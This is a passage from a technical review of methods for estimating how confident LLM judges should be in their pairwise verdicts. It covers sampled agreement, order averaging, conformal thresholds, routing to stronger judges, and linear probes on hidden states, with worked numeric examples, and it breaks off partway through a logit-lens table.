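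Ten samples still give a coarse estimate. The confidence can only move in steps of 0.1, and if the judge would choose B in 70% of an unlimited number of runs, the share of B choices in ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Each comparison also requires ten full judgments, including the reasoning.

More samples would reduce the noise, but they can't fix the main weakness, which is that agreement measures how repeatable a verdict is. A judge that reliably falls for the tidy layout of answer B will choose it ten times out of ten. On JudgeBench, sampled agreement made the Llama judges overconfident and the Qwen judges underconfident, so no single correction would suit both. (For GPT-OSS-20B, the main text of the paper reports underconfidence and the appendix overconfidence.)

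*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement as a confidence signal, using 265,000 sampled answers to exam questions. The main test drew 50 answers to each question in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, compared with 52% of all GPQA cases, so high agreement barely reduced the risk of error. When GPT-4.1-mini reasoned in writing, its error rate at the same level of agreement was 28%. Across all models and settings, agreement was positively but weakly correlated with being right.

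Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Ding shuffled them for 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across orders in only 56% of cases. Consulting a different model doesn't fully solve the problem, because models share some of their errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge that uses sampled agreement also assumes that repeated answers are more likely to be right.

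Agreement between repeated runs has also performed poorly as a confidence measure for LLM judges. Badshah and colleagues ran two Qwen judges five times per comparison, each time with a different set of worked examples in the prompt, and used the share of matching verdicts as the confidence. Its AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 over three benchmarks. A method that uses only two runs, one in each answer order, scored between 0.69 and 0.81.

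### Agreement across the two answer orders

Swapping the order of the answers will expose a judge's bias towards whichever comes second, which repeating the same prompt would hide. The crude version of this check shows the judge the pair in both orders and sets the confidence to 1 if the judge picks the same answer twice and 0.5 if it doesn't.

Order averaging keeps more of the information. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives one particular answer in the original order, and p₂ the probability it gives the same answer after the swap. Then

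p̄ = (p₁ + p₂)/2,

and the confidence is p̄ or 1 − p̄, whichever is larger. Suppose the judge gives the €80 answer 0.9 when it comes second and 0.4 when it comes first. The average is 0.65. The €80 answer still wins, but with much less confidence than the first run suggested. Badshah and colleagues turn p̄ into an entropy,

s = −[p̄ ln p̄ + (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄)],

which is largest when p̄ is one half and falls to 0 as p̄ approaches 0 or 1. It ranks verdicts in the same order as the confidence does, only reversed. In their tests, averaging had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than vote counting for every judge and benchmark.

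The second run helps more when the judge reverses verdicts it gave with high confidence. Li and colleagues showed 1,850 pairs to each of their judges in both orders. GPT-6 reversed 23 of its verdicts, all with a confidence below 0.9, so a threshold at 0.9 would have caught them without the swap. About half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reversals and 70% of Qwen3.5 27B's came at a confidence of 0.9 or above. Order averaging raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.69 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5 27B.

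The second run, with the answers swapped, doubles the compute and only exposes errors that depend on position. If the judge picks the €80 answer because of its heading and tidy paragraphs, it will do so in either order.

### Choosing a threshold with an error guarantee

None of these signals is calibrated well enough for a developer to set a threshold of 0.9 and expect at most 10% errors among the accepted verdicts. Badshah and colleagues tried this on MT-Bench, using token probabilities from one ordering of the two responses. Depending on the judge, 81% to 95% of the verdicts met the threshold, and 18% to 25% of those were wrong.

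Their alternative, SCOPE, comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use labelled examples to turn any score into a decision rule with a bounded error rate. The developer first chooses the highest acceptable error rate among accepted verdicts, α, and collects a calibration set of comparisons with labels. For each possible threshold, let k be the number of calibration verdicts it would accept and m the number of those that are wrong. The threshold passes if

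m − αk ≤ −1, or equivalently (m + 1)/k ≤ α.

SCOPE uses the most lenient threshold that passes. If no threshold passes, it accepts no verdicts. With α = 0.1, a threshold that accepts 10 verdicts passes only if all 10 are right, and one that accepts 500 passes with up to 49 errors. The added 1 allows for the next verdict, which has no label and may be wrong.

The method assumes that the calibration comparisons and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Two random halves of the same dataset meet this assumption, but comparisons from a new benchmark, or of answers from a newly released model, may not.

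Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 pairs from each benchmark, used half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits. With α = 0.1, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. The share of verdicts accepted varied far more:

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | 59% | 43% |
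| Qwen2.5 14B | 50% | 89% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 98% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 94% | 58% |

A stricter limit is expensive. With α = 0.05, the smallest judge could keep only 1.8% of its MT-Bench verdicts and the largest 7.2%.

The SCOPE paper also tests a simpler rule that picks a threshold from the calibration errors without the safety margin. For the smallest judge on MT-Bench, this rule accepted 10% of the verdicts, against SCOPE's 25%, and still exceeded the error limit. However, the simpler rule used token probabilities from one answer order, while SCOPE averaged over both orders, so part of SCOPE's extra coverage comes from the better signal rather than from the rule.

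Badshah and colleagues claim too much in their theorem that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays at or below α for any score, as long as the data are exchangeable. Suppose α is 10%, a judge is wrong 30% of the time, and its confidence scores are random numbers. In about 3% of calibration sets (0.7¹⁰), the ten most confident verdicts will all be right by chance, and the rule will set a threshold there or at a more lenient point. New verdicts that pass it will still be wrong 30% of the time. The proof wrongly assumes that a new verdict is still interchangeable with the calibration verdicts after the rule has picked a threshold because the calibration verdicts that pass it have few errors. The measured error rates therefore support the method better than the theorem does, but they are averages over many splits, so a single calibration set can still lead to a higher rate. Other methods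 put a statistical upper bound on the error rate before accepting a threshold, but they reject more verdicts.

The procedure uses only a ranking of the verdicts and a set of labels, so a probe's score could replace the order-averaged probability with the same guarantee. The probe wouldn't need to be calibrated, since the labels set the threshold. The calibration comparisons would have to be separate from the probe's training data, because a probe's scores look better on examples it was fitted to than on new ones.

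### Sending doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge

A rejected verdict can go to another model instead of a person. Li and colleagues tested a two-stage system that starts with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV costs less than 0.5% as much as GPT-6. It judges each pair in both orders, and if its average confidence is below a threshold, GPT-6 decides instead.

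They set the threshold at 0.9, the most lenient value that kept accuracy on 96 labelled pairs within two percentage points of GPT-6's. They then used the same threshold on 1,610 new pairs.

| | RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | JudgeBench (270 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 92.8% right | 81.3% right |
| JEV, then GPT-6 if unsure | 93.7% right | 92.2% right |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.4% right | 93.0% right |
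| Pairs sent to GPT-6 | 24.8% | 64.8% |
| Cost relative to GPT-6 alone | 27% | 67% |

Overall, the 31.5% of pairs sent to GPT-6 contained 85% of JEV's errors. On RewardBench, the two judges together were more accurate than GPT-6 alone because they make different mistakes.

The threshold was less reliable than these figures suggest. When another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was the second judge, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7, and accuracy on JudgeBench was 4.8 points lower than with GPT-5.6 Sol alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench. Li and colleagues then adopted a stricter rule, which used 100 labels from each new dataset and allowed for sampling error in the estimated loss of accuracy. In a live test on 570 further pairs, the system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it had to send 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so the saving was only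 about a quarter.

Routing also works less well when a wrong answer is persuasive. The benchmark RM-Bench varies the style of answers while keeping their content fixed. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99, it was wrong on 13 of 249 when the styles matched and 26 of 215 when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. A threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of these errors.

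## Training a probe to predict whether the verdict is right

A correctness probe is trained on labelled verdicts to find a signal in the judge's hidden states that separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Most output-based methods use such labels, if at all, only to set a threshold for a signal that the judge already outputs.

### The recipe

Radharapu and colleagues build a probe for one judge in five steps:

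1. Run the judge on a labelled comparison, with a prompt that asks it to reason before its verdict and to voice any doubt in that reasoning.
2. Save the residual stream at the last token, from one layer near the middle of the model.
3. Compare the verdict with the label, and record y = 1 if they match and y = 0 if they don't.
4. Repeat this for 4,000 comparisons, then fit a single linear layer, w·h + b, that minimizes the average squared difference between the score and y.
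5. For a new comparison, run the judge once, compute the score from the same layer and token, and clip it to between 0 and 1.

Asking the judge to express doubt is partly meant to help the probe. The hidden state at the last token can reflect any hedging in the reasoning, so the probe can use what the judge wrote as well as information the judge didn't state.

Half of the training examples are labeled with answer keys and half with human choices. Training uses a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.01 and a batch size of 4, and passes over the data 10 times, for a total of 10,000 updates. Radharapu and colleagues repeat the procedure on three random splits of the data, get nearly the same results each time, and report the averages.

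Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update to discourage extreme values, but it has almost no effect here. In its usual form, it multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.0001 × 0.01 at each update, which reduces them by 1% over the whole of training. This matters because the hidden states of seven of the eight judges have more than 4,000 entries, and a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Success on the training data is therefore no evidence that a probe has learned anything, so it has to be tested on verdicts it hasn't seen.

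### The training data

All the labels come from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a two-part benchmark for testing reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE.

PPE Preference comes from Chatbot Arena, where a user writes a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes on which is better. The original release contains 16,038 votes from 6,120 people, and just over half of the requests are in English. Radharapu and colleagues use 10,200 of these comparisons. The rest are probably ties, which Frick and colleagues also leave out when they measure accuracy.

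For PPE Correctness, Frick and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each of five benchmarks and had a model answer each one 32 times. They did this with four models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. After marking every answer with an answer key or an automatic test, they discarded most questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This left 2,555 sets of answers, and they drew five pairs from each, pairing a right answer with a wrong one. That gives 12,775 pairs, consistent with the 12,700 that Radharapu and colleagues report.

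Both answers in such a pair come from the same model, so a judge can't succeed by recognizing the stronger model's style. Under this design, up to five pairs share a question, which complicates any random split into training and test data.

### The eight judges

Three of the judges are general-purpose models used with only a prompt: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Three more, from the J1 family, are versions of the same models fine-tuned for judging. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained the Llama versions by reinforcement learning on 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers. For 17,000 of the pairs, a model produced the worse answer by responding to a distorted version of the user's request. The other 5,000 each contain a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The training rewards the judge for right verdicts, and also for verdicts that stay right when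 the answers swap places.

The last two, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-20B, are mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Radharapu and colleagues included them because such models may encode uncertainty differently.

| Judge | Layer read | Right on PPE Correctness | Right on PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 16 of 32 | 56.1% | 57.7% |
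| J1-Llama 8B | 16 of 32 | 60.2% | 60.5% |
| Llama 70B | 32 of 80 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| J1-Llama 70B | 32 of 80 | 72.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 16 of 64 | 77.7% | 67.2% |
| J1-Qwen 32B | 16 of 64 | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 of 24 | 74.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 of 48 | 54.3% | 53.1% |

The PPE Correctness column averages the judge's accuracy over the five benchmarks. Fine-tuning helped the Llama judges, mostly on questions with an answer key, but it didn't help the Qwen judge. Llama 4 Scout is barely more accurate than chance on either part, so nearly half of its probe's training examples are wrong verdicts.

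### One training update

In the coat example, the judge's hidden state after its verdict was h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and a probe with w = (0.1, 0.3, −0.2) and b = 0.55 gave a score of 0.35. Suppose the probe is partway through training with these weights and the coat comparison is the next example. The judge chose B and the label is A, so y = 0 and the squared error is 0.35² = 0.1225.

To reduce the error, the training algorithm needs to know how it changes with each parameter. For a score c, the slope is 2(c − y)hᵢ for weight i and 2(c − y) for the constant b:

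slopes for w = 0.7 × (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) = (1.4, −0.7, 0.35), slope for b = 0.7.

Gradient descent moves each parameter against its slope, by the slope times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new values are

w = (0.03, 0.335, −0.2175), b = 0.515.

The same hidden state now gets a score of 0.06 − 0.335 − 0.109 + 0.515 = 0.13, and the squared error falls to 0.017.

The actual learning rate is 500 times smaller, so a plain step would only move the score from 0.3500 to 0.3496. Each update also averages the slopes over four examples. (Radharapu and colleagues don't name their optimizer. They use Hugging Face's transformers library, whose default, AdamW, also rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its slopes.)

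The update lowered the weights on the entries that were positive in this state and raised the weight on the negative one, so similar states will score lower. Right verdicts change the weights in the opposite direction. If an entry is equally high for right and wrong verdicts, these changes roughly cancel and its weight doesn't grow much. If an entry differs between the two groups, its weight keeps growing until the scores fit the labels.

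### Why squared error yields a probability

The labels are all 0 or 1, yet the probe learns to give values in between. Suppose ten training comparisons leave the judge in almost the same hidden state and seven of its verdicts are right. The probe has to give all ten about the same score c, and the total squared error is

7(1 − c)² + 3c²,

which is smallest at c = 0.7, the share of right verdicts. Not every measure of error has this property. The total absolute error would be 7(1 − c) + 3c = 7 − 4c, which is smallest at c = 1, so a probe trained on it would be certain about verdicts that are wrong three times in ten.

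Let p(h) be the true probability that a verdict with hidden state h is right. We can't observe p(h) directly, but fitting the probe to the 0/1 labels by minimizing squared error moves its score towards p(h), even when no two hidden states are alike. This is because the squared error is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule.

This argument requires a probe that can produce any score for any hidden state, which a linear probe can't do. A linear probe learns the weighted sum that best approximates p(h). Because a weighted sum has no upper or lower limit, some scores will fall below 0 or above 1, which is why the recipe clips them. Clipping never moves a score further from the true probability, which always lies between 0 and 1.

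Because the probe includes the constant b, its average score on the training data at the best fit equals the share of right verdicts there. That share is between about 54% and 72%, depending on the judge. The average score should be higher on much easier comparisons, but only to the extent that the hidden states reflect the difference in difficulty.

### Squared error or cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, −[y log c + (1 − y) log(1 − c)], is the more common choice for a two-way classifier, with the score first passed through the logistic function. It is also a proper scoring rule. For the ten comparisons above, the total is −7 log c − 3 log(1 − c), which is also smallest at c = 0.7. There is no obvious reason for cross-entropy to give worse probabilities.

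In the tests by Radharapu and colleagues, it usually did. They compared the two losses on three judges, with these ECEs (lower is better):

| Test data | Llama 70B, squared | Llama 70B, cross-ent. | Qwen 32B, squared | Qwen 32B, cross-ent. | GPT-OSS, squared | GPT-OSS, cross-ent. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
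| JudgeBench | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| RewardBench | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Probes trained with squared error have better weighted Kuiper statistics than those trained with cross-entropy in all nine comparisons on the first three datasets, but worse ones in all three on RewardBench. This pattern suggests that the cross-entropy probes simply gave higher confidences, which are usually justified on RewardBench because the judges are right about nine times out of ten there.

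Overfitting could explain the difference. When a probe has enough weights to separate the training examples perfectly, cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow, because only an infinite score corresponds to complete certainty. Squared error is lowest when the scores equal the labels and rises if they overshoot. Long training could therefore make a cross-entropy probe much more overconfident than one trained with squared error.

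The other possibility is a mismatch of scales. Radharapu and colleagues say they use "the probe's logits as the confidence scores", after clipping them to the range from 0 to 1. A logit is normally the score before the logistic function is applied. Clipping is harmless for a probe trained on squared error, because its raw score is already on the scale of a probability, but it would be a serious mistake for a probe trained on cross-entropy. It would leave a raw score of 0.41 unchanged, although that score stands for a probability of 60%, and it would turn a raw score of 1.1, which stands for 75%, into certainty. Every verdict with less than an even chance of being right would get a confidence of 0. They don't say clearly whether they applied the logistic function to the cross-entropy probes' outputs before evaluating them.

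Other figures in the same comparison are hard to reconcile. With one setting of focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the probe already fits well, the weighted Kuiper statistic for Llama 70B on RewardBench is 0.60. If scores lie between 0 and 1, this is impossible under the paper's own definitions. A right verdict with confidence c can raise the running total by at most c(1 − c)/n, which never exceeds 0.25/n, and a wrong verdict can lower it by at most 1/n. Since this judge is right on 89% of RewardBench, the statistic can't exceed about 0.22. The results for the squared-error probes also differ from the main results. For Qwen 32B on PPE Correctness, the ECE is 0.08 in the loss comparison and 0.03 in the main table.

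*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports the opposite result for question answering. Five open models answered questions, and probes then predicted whether each answer was right. Logistic regression, which minimizes cross-entropy, had ECEs of 0.10 on factual questions, 0.15 on logic and 0.22 on mathematics. Ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights, had ECEs of 0.22, 0.26 and 0.33. Kale first compressed each hidden state to 128 numbers and trained on 600 examples, so the probes had far fewer weights than examples. That would remove most of the opportunity for overfitting, which may explain the different result, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

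Squared error is a reasonable default for a judge, but nobody has shown that it is better in general. A developer who has saved the hidden states can train both kinds of probe with little compute and compare them on held-out verdicts.

### Which layer to read

Radharapu and colleagues choose the layer by its performance on validation data and conclude that middle layers work best. They use "middle" loosely, since the layers they chose lie between a quarter and half of the way through the model. They describe the peak in their layer-comparison curves as lying around layers 16 to 64, depending on the size of the model. Layer 64 is the last layer in Qwen 32B, and layer 8, which they chose for GPT-OSS-20B, is below that range.

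Kale's results on question answering cover two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. The ECE of probes that read the hidden state after the model had answered was as follows:

| Model and task | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, factual | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, logic | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
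| Qwen 32B, factual | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 32B, logic | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 32B, mathematics | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Layer 16 is best in every row, and Radharapu and colleagues also used it for both models. Avoiding the extremes matters more than the exact choice of layer, since layer 24 is never more than 0.04 worse than layer 16.

Other work found the best layers somewhat deeper. In *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), probes on trivia questions were poor in early layers, improved until about the midpoint and usually peaked somewhere after it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested all 36 layers of an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model and found that layers 19 to 24 best separated right forecasts from wrong ones. A plausible reason for the decline towards the end is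 that the last layers mainly prepare the next token, which after a verdict may be just a closing tag.

### Before or after the reasoning

The recipe uses the judge's hidden state after the judge has finished. If the state before the reasoning were just as informative, a developer could send a doubtful comparison elsewhere without first generating the reasoning.

The closest evidence from judges comes from *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026), which trained linear probes to predict whether a judge would change its verdict if the two answers swapped places, rather than whether the verdict was right. The probes read the hidden state just before the verdict token, after the judge had reasoned briefly, in three small Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, their AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.85, which was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of a predictor that combined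 the judge's stated confidence, its verdict-token scores, the lengths of the answers and the verdict itself.

Verdicts that flip when the two responses are swapped are more often wrong. The original verdict was right 47% to 51% of the time when it flipped, depending on the judge, and 60% to 69% of the time when it didn't. A probe that predicts flips might therefore replace some of the second runs that order averaging requires, though Shaik and colleagues did not test how many. It would miss any error that the judge makes in both orders.

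Direct comparisons of early and late reading come from question answering and forecasting, not from judging. Kale asked each model how confident it was, once before it answered and once afterwards, and trained separate probes on the hidden states at the end of those two requests. The later probes were better in all three subjects. Kale also trained a third kind of probe, which reads the early state but learns to predict the later probe's output instead of the 0/1 label. It recovered part of the difference:

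| AUROC | Read before the answer | Read before, trained on the later probe | Read after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Reading afterwards cost 2.2 to 2.5 times as much, because the model had to write its answer first.

Probing later in the reasoning helped less in forecasting. Sarfati and colleagues gave their model questions about news events, usually with several articles, and probed it at seven points from the start of its reasoning to the end. A probe at the start had an AUROC of about 0.76, roughly the same as the probe they adopted, which reads late in the reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family seems to settle on most forecasts early, since it gave its usual answer to 67% of the questions when they made it answer without any reasoning.

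A judge comparing two retirement toasts may resemble the forecaster and already have a preference after reading both. A judge comparing two solutions to a mathematics problem has to do some reasoning first, and until then its hidden state may show only that the problem is hard. This is a guess by analogy, but testing it would only require changing the token at which step 2 saves the hidden state.

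### One token or the whole text

A single hidden state can hold only limited information about a thousand tokens of reasoning. Pooling instead combines the states of many tokens before the weighted sum. Sarfati and colleagues compare three forms of pooling. Let x₁, …, x_N be the hidden states of the N tokens at one layer.

- Mean pooling takes their plain average, (1/N) Σ xᵢ.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, Σ aᵢxᵢ. The weights aᵢ come from a softmax over the products q·xᵢ, where q is a vector learned in training, so the probe can concentrate on a few informative tokens.
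- Covariance pooling first reduces each state to two short lists of k numbers, Lᵀxᵢ and Rᵀxᵢ, with learned matrices L and R. It then averages the products of every number in the first list with every number in the second, which gives a k × k table. The table records which features tend to be high at the same tokens, something an average loses.

On the forecasting model, attention probes separated right from wrong forecasts well but were consistently overconfident. Covariance probes separated them equally well and were much better calibrated. The best covariance probe had an ECE of 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The ranking of methods was less clear on two other models. Sarfati and colleagues recommend simple mean pooling for GLM-4.7-Flash (ECE 0.054) and an attention probe for GLM-4.5-Air (ECE 0.102). On competition mathematics, they returned to the last token before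 the answer, based on validation data. With the standard Qwen3 8B, that probe had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for the model's token probabilities.

Only mean pooling keeps the probe linear in the hidden states, and it adds no parameters. A covariance probe with k = 64 on hidden states of 4,096 entries has more than half a million parameters. Sarfati and colleagues trained on about 52,000 questions, with one labelled forecast for each, while Radharapu and colleagues used about 4,000 examples for a judge. With 4,000 labelled verdicts, using the last token or mean pooling is safer.

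### What the method requires

The developer needs access to the judge's hidden states, which rules out commercial models that return only text, including most of the strongest judges. With an open model, the developer can record the hidden states after the judge has finished writing. Shaik and colleagues saved each judgment, then ran the same tokens through the model again to get the hidden states. They checked that the second pass led to the same verdict.

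Labels are the larger expense. Radharapu and colleagues note that the method doesn't work in domains where there are no correct verdicts to learn from. They used 4,000 labels and didn't test smaller numbers, but studies of question answering suggest that fewer might be enough. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used an even simpler probe, whose weights are the average hidden state for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. It performed well with 160 trivia questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the result from 48,540. Kale's probes stopped improving much after 300 to 400 examples. However, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe only ranks answers and gives no probabilities, and both studies used a narrower range of questions than PPE does. The trivia probes were also close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however many trivia questions they were trained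 on. A probe for a judge that handles code, mathematics and chat will probably need labels from all three.

Training and using a probe takes very little computation compared with running the model. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a probe to 10,000 saved hidden states in under three minutes on an ordinary processor, and spent nearly all of their computing time running the models. A trained probe for Llama 8B adds 4,096 multiplications to a judgment that already takes billions of them for every token.

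A probe is also specific to one judge. Radharapu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the eight judges, including pairs that share an architecture, such as Llama 8B and J1-Llama 8B. They warn that a probe may need retraining whenever the judge is fine-tuned, because the hidden states may then hold the same information in a different form. The new hidden states have the same length as the old ones, so an outdated probe still gives a plausible number for every verdict, and checking whether those numbers are still right requires fresh labels.

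## Training a probe to read the preference itself

A correctness probe needs examples of the judge's mistakes, which are scarce when the judge is accurate. If a judge is right 95% of the time, 4,000 labelled comparisons contain only about 200 wrong verdicts. A preference probe avoids this problem because it is trained to predict which answer is better, regardless of the judge's verdict. Swapping the order of the answers in half of the comparisons gives roughly equal numbers of "first is better" and "second is better" labels, however accurate the judge is. The probe's prediction can also support the judge's verdict, cast doubt on it or replace it.

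### Contrast pairs

Maiya and colleagues turn each comparison into two prompts that differ only in their last token. Both prompts end with a sentence that names the better answer, which is "Choice 1" in one and "Choice 2" in the other. They save the hidden state at the last token, after the last layer. Burns and colleagues call such texts a contrast pair.

The two hidden states have a lot in common, such as the topic and the wording of both answers. They differ in two ways. One text ends in a "1" and the other in a "2", and one makes a true claim about which answer is better while the other makes a false one. The probe needs only the second difference. Subtraction removes what the states share, and centring removes the effect of the digit:

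d = (h₁ − m₁) − (h₂ − m₂).

Here h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states for the endings "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of those states over the whole dataset. Four invented comparisons, with hidden states of three entries, show what each step does:

| Comparison | Better answer | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | d, after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat price | Choice 1 | (7, 4, 3) | (7, −2, −1) | (0, 6, 4) | (0, 2, 4) |
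| Retirement toast | Choice 2 | (−3, 2, 0) | (−3, −1, 2) | (0, 3, −2) | (0, −1, −2) |
| Bug fix | Choice 1 | (1, 3, 2) | (1, −2, 0) | (0, 5, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Story ending | Choice 2 | (4, 0, −3) | (4, −2, 1) | (0, 2, −4) | (0, −2, −4) |

The first entry varies a lot between comparisons, but it depends only on the text that both copies share, so the subtraction cancels it. The second entry of h₁ − h₂ is always positive, because ending in "1" raises it whichever answer is better. Subtracting the average difference, (0, 4, 0), removes this effect, and the remaining vectors point one way when Choice 1 is better and the opposite way when Choice 2 is. Real hidden states are much messier, and the method assumes they are at least roughly sums of separate features like these.

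Centring also removes any constant bias towards one position, provided that each position holds the better answer about equally often. If Choice 1 were always better, the average difference would contain much of the preference signal, and centring would remove it.

With labels, Maiya and colleagues fit a logistic regression:

P(Choice 1 is better) = σ(w·d).

The formula has no constant b because the centring makes it unnecessary. If training gave w = (0, 0.1, 0.2), the coat comparison would score 1.0, which gives a probability of 0.73, and the toast comparison would score −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38.

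Without labels, they take the first principal component of the d vectors, the direction in which the vectors vary most. In the table, that is the line through (0, 1, 2). The component doesn't show which end of the line means "Choice 1 is better". Burns and colleagues faced the same ambiguity and, for simplicity, scored their probe using whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy, which a developer without labels can't do. Very few labels are enough to choose the right end, though. If a probe separates the pairs with 80% accuracy, a majority vote over 11 labelled comparisons will be correct about 99% of the time.

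A more serious assumption is that the truth of the final sentence is the most prominent difference left after centring. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that other features may be more prominent, and adds a clustering step to remove them. If the answers in a set of comparisons differ more in length than in quality, the first component could easily capture length. Such a simple method is still a reasonable choice, because *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found signs that much of the performance of Burns and colleagues' method comes from contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning, and that their special training objective may matter little.

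### Results on chat, text quality and common sense

Maiya and colleagues tested 15 models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, with 0.5 billion to 123 billion parameters. Besides the chat comparisons in MT-Bench, they used three datasets of text quality and three of common sense. NEWSROOM and SummEval contain news summaries, and HANNA contains short stories. All three include human scores for qualities such as coherence, and the researchers converted these scores into pairwise comparisons. ROCStories tests whether a model can pick the more sensible story ending, MCTACO whether it can answer a question about a passage, and CaTeRS whether it can tell which of two events came first.

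The baseline was the model's own probabilities for "1" and "2", averaged over both answer orders. That takes two passes through the model, the same number as a contrast pair.

On MT-Bench, probes with and without labels both reached an F1 score of roughly 0.8, higher than the baseline. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is usually close to accuracy for a balanced choice between two options.) On the other six datasets combined, the label-free probe beat the baseline for every model except the smallest Qwen. Within a model family, a probe on a small model almost always did better than prompting a much larger one.

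Training on 5,000 labelled examples improved the probes further, most of all on text quality, where the labels are more subjective. In tests on the three Gemma 2 models, these probes also beat both full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same examples. LoRA uses less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights. However, all the fine-tuning runs made only one pass over the data, and Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake probes when labels are plentiful.

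The choice of layer mattered more for probes trained without labels. Probes trained with labels improved smoothly and were close to their best performance by 40% to 50% of the way through the model. Label-free probes stayed at an F1 of about 0.5 and then jumped to about 0.8, with the jump coming earlier in larger models. This is probably because probes trained with labels can detect a preference signal as soon as it exists, while label-free probes use the first principal component, which captures the signal only once it is the largest source of variance.

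These tests measured how often the probe chose the right answer. They didn't measure calibration, so it is unknown whether the choices to which such a probe assigns a probability of 0.73 would be right 73% of the time.

### The logit-lens read-out

Mukherjee and Sitaram take hidden states from the position where the judge is about to give its verdict, without appending an answer to the comparison. They interpret these states with the judge's output layer.

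To produce a token, a model normalizes its last hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The logit lens applies these same two operations to the hidden states of earlier layers, as if the model had stopped there. This can work because every layer adds to the same running sum, so a leaning towards "A" halfway through may already point in the direction that the output layer converts into "A". Each layer then gives a single number. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't spell out the formula, but the natural choice is the gap between the logits of the two verdicts:

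v_ℓ = (u_A − u_B)·norm(h_ℓ),

where u_A and u_B are the rows of the unembedding for "A" and "B".

The lens works better on some models than others. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that, on a sample text, it produces nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and fixes this with a learned correction at each layer. The judge probe can still work when some layers are misleading, because training can give those layers zero or negative weight.

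The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the read-out averages the two results. For an imaginary judge with four layers, the values for the coat comparison might be as follows, with positive numbers favouring the correct €75 answer:

| Layer | €75 answer first | €75 answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
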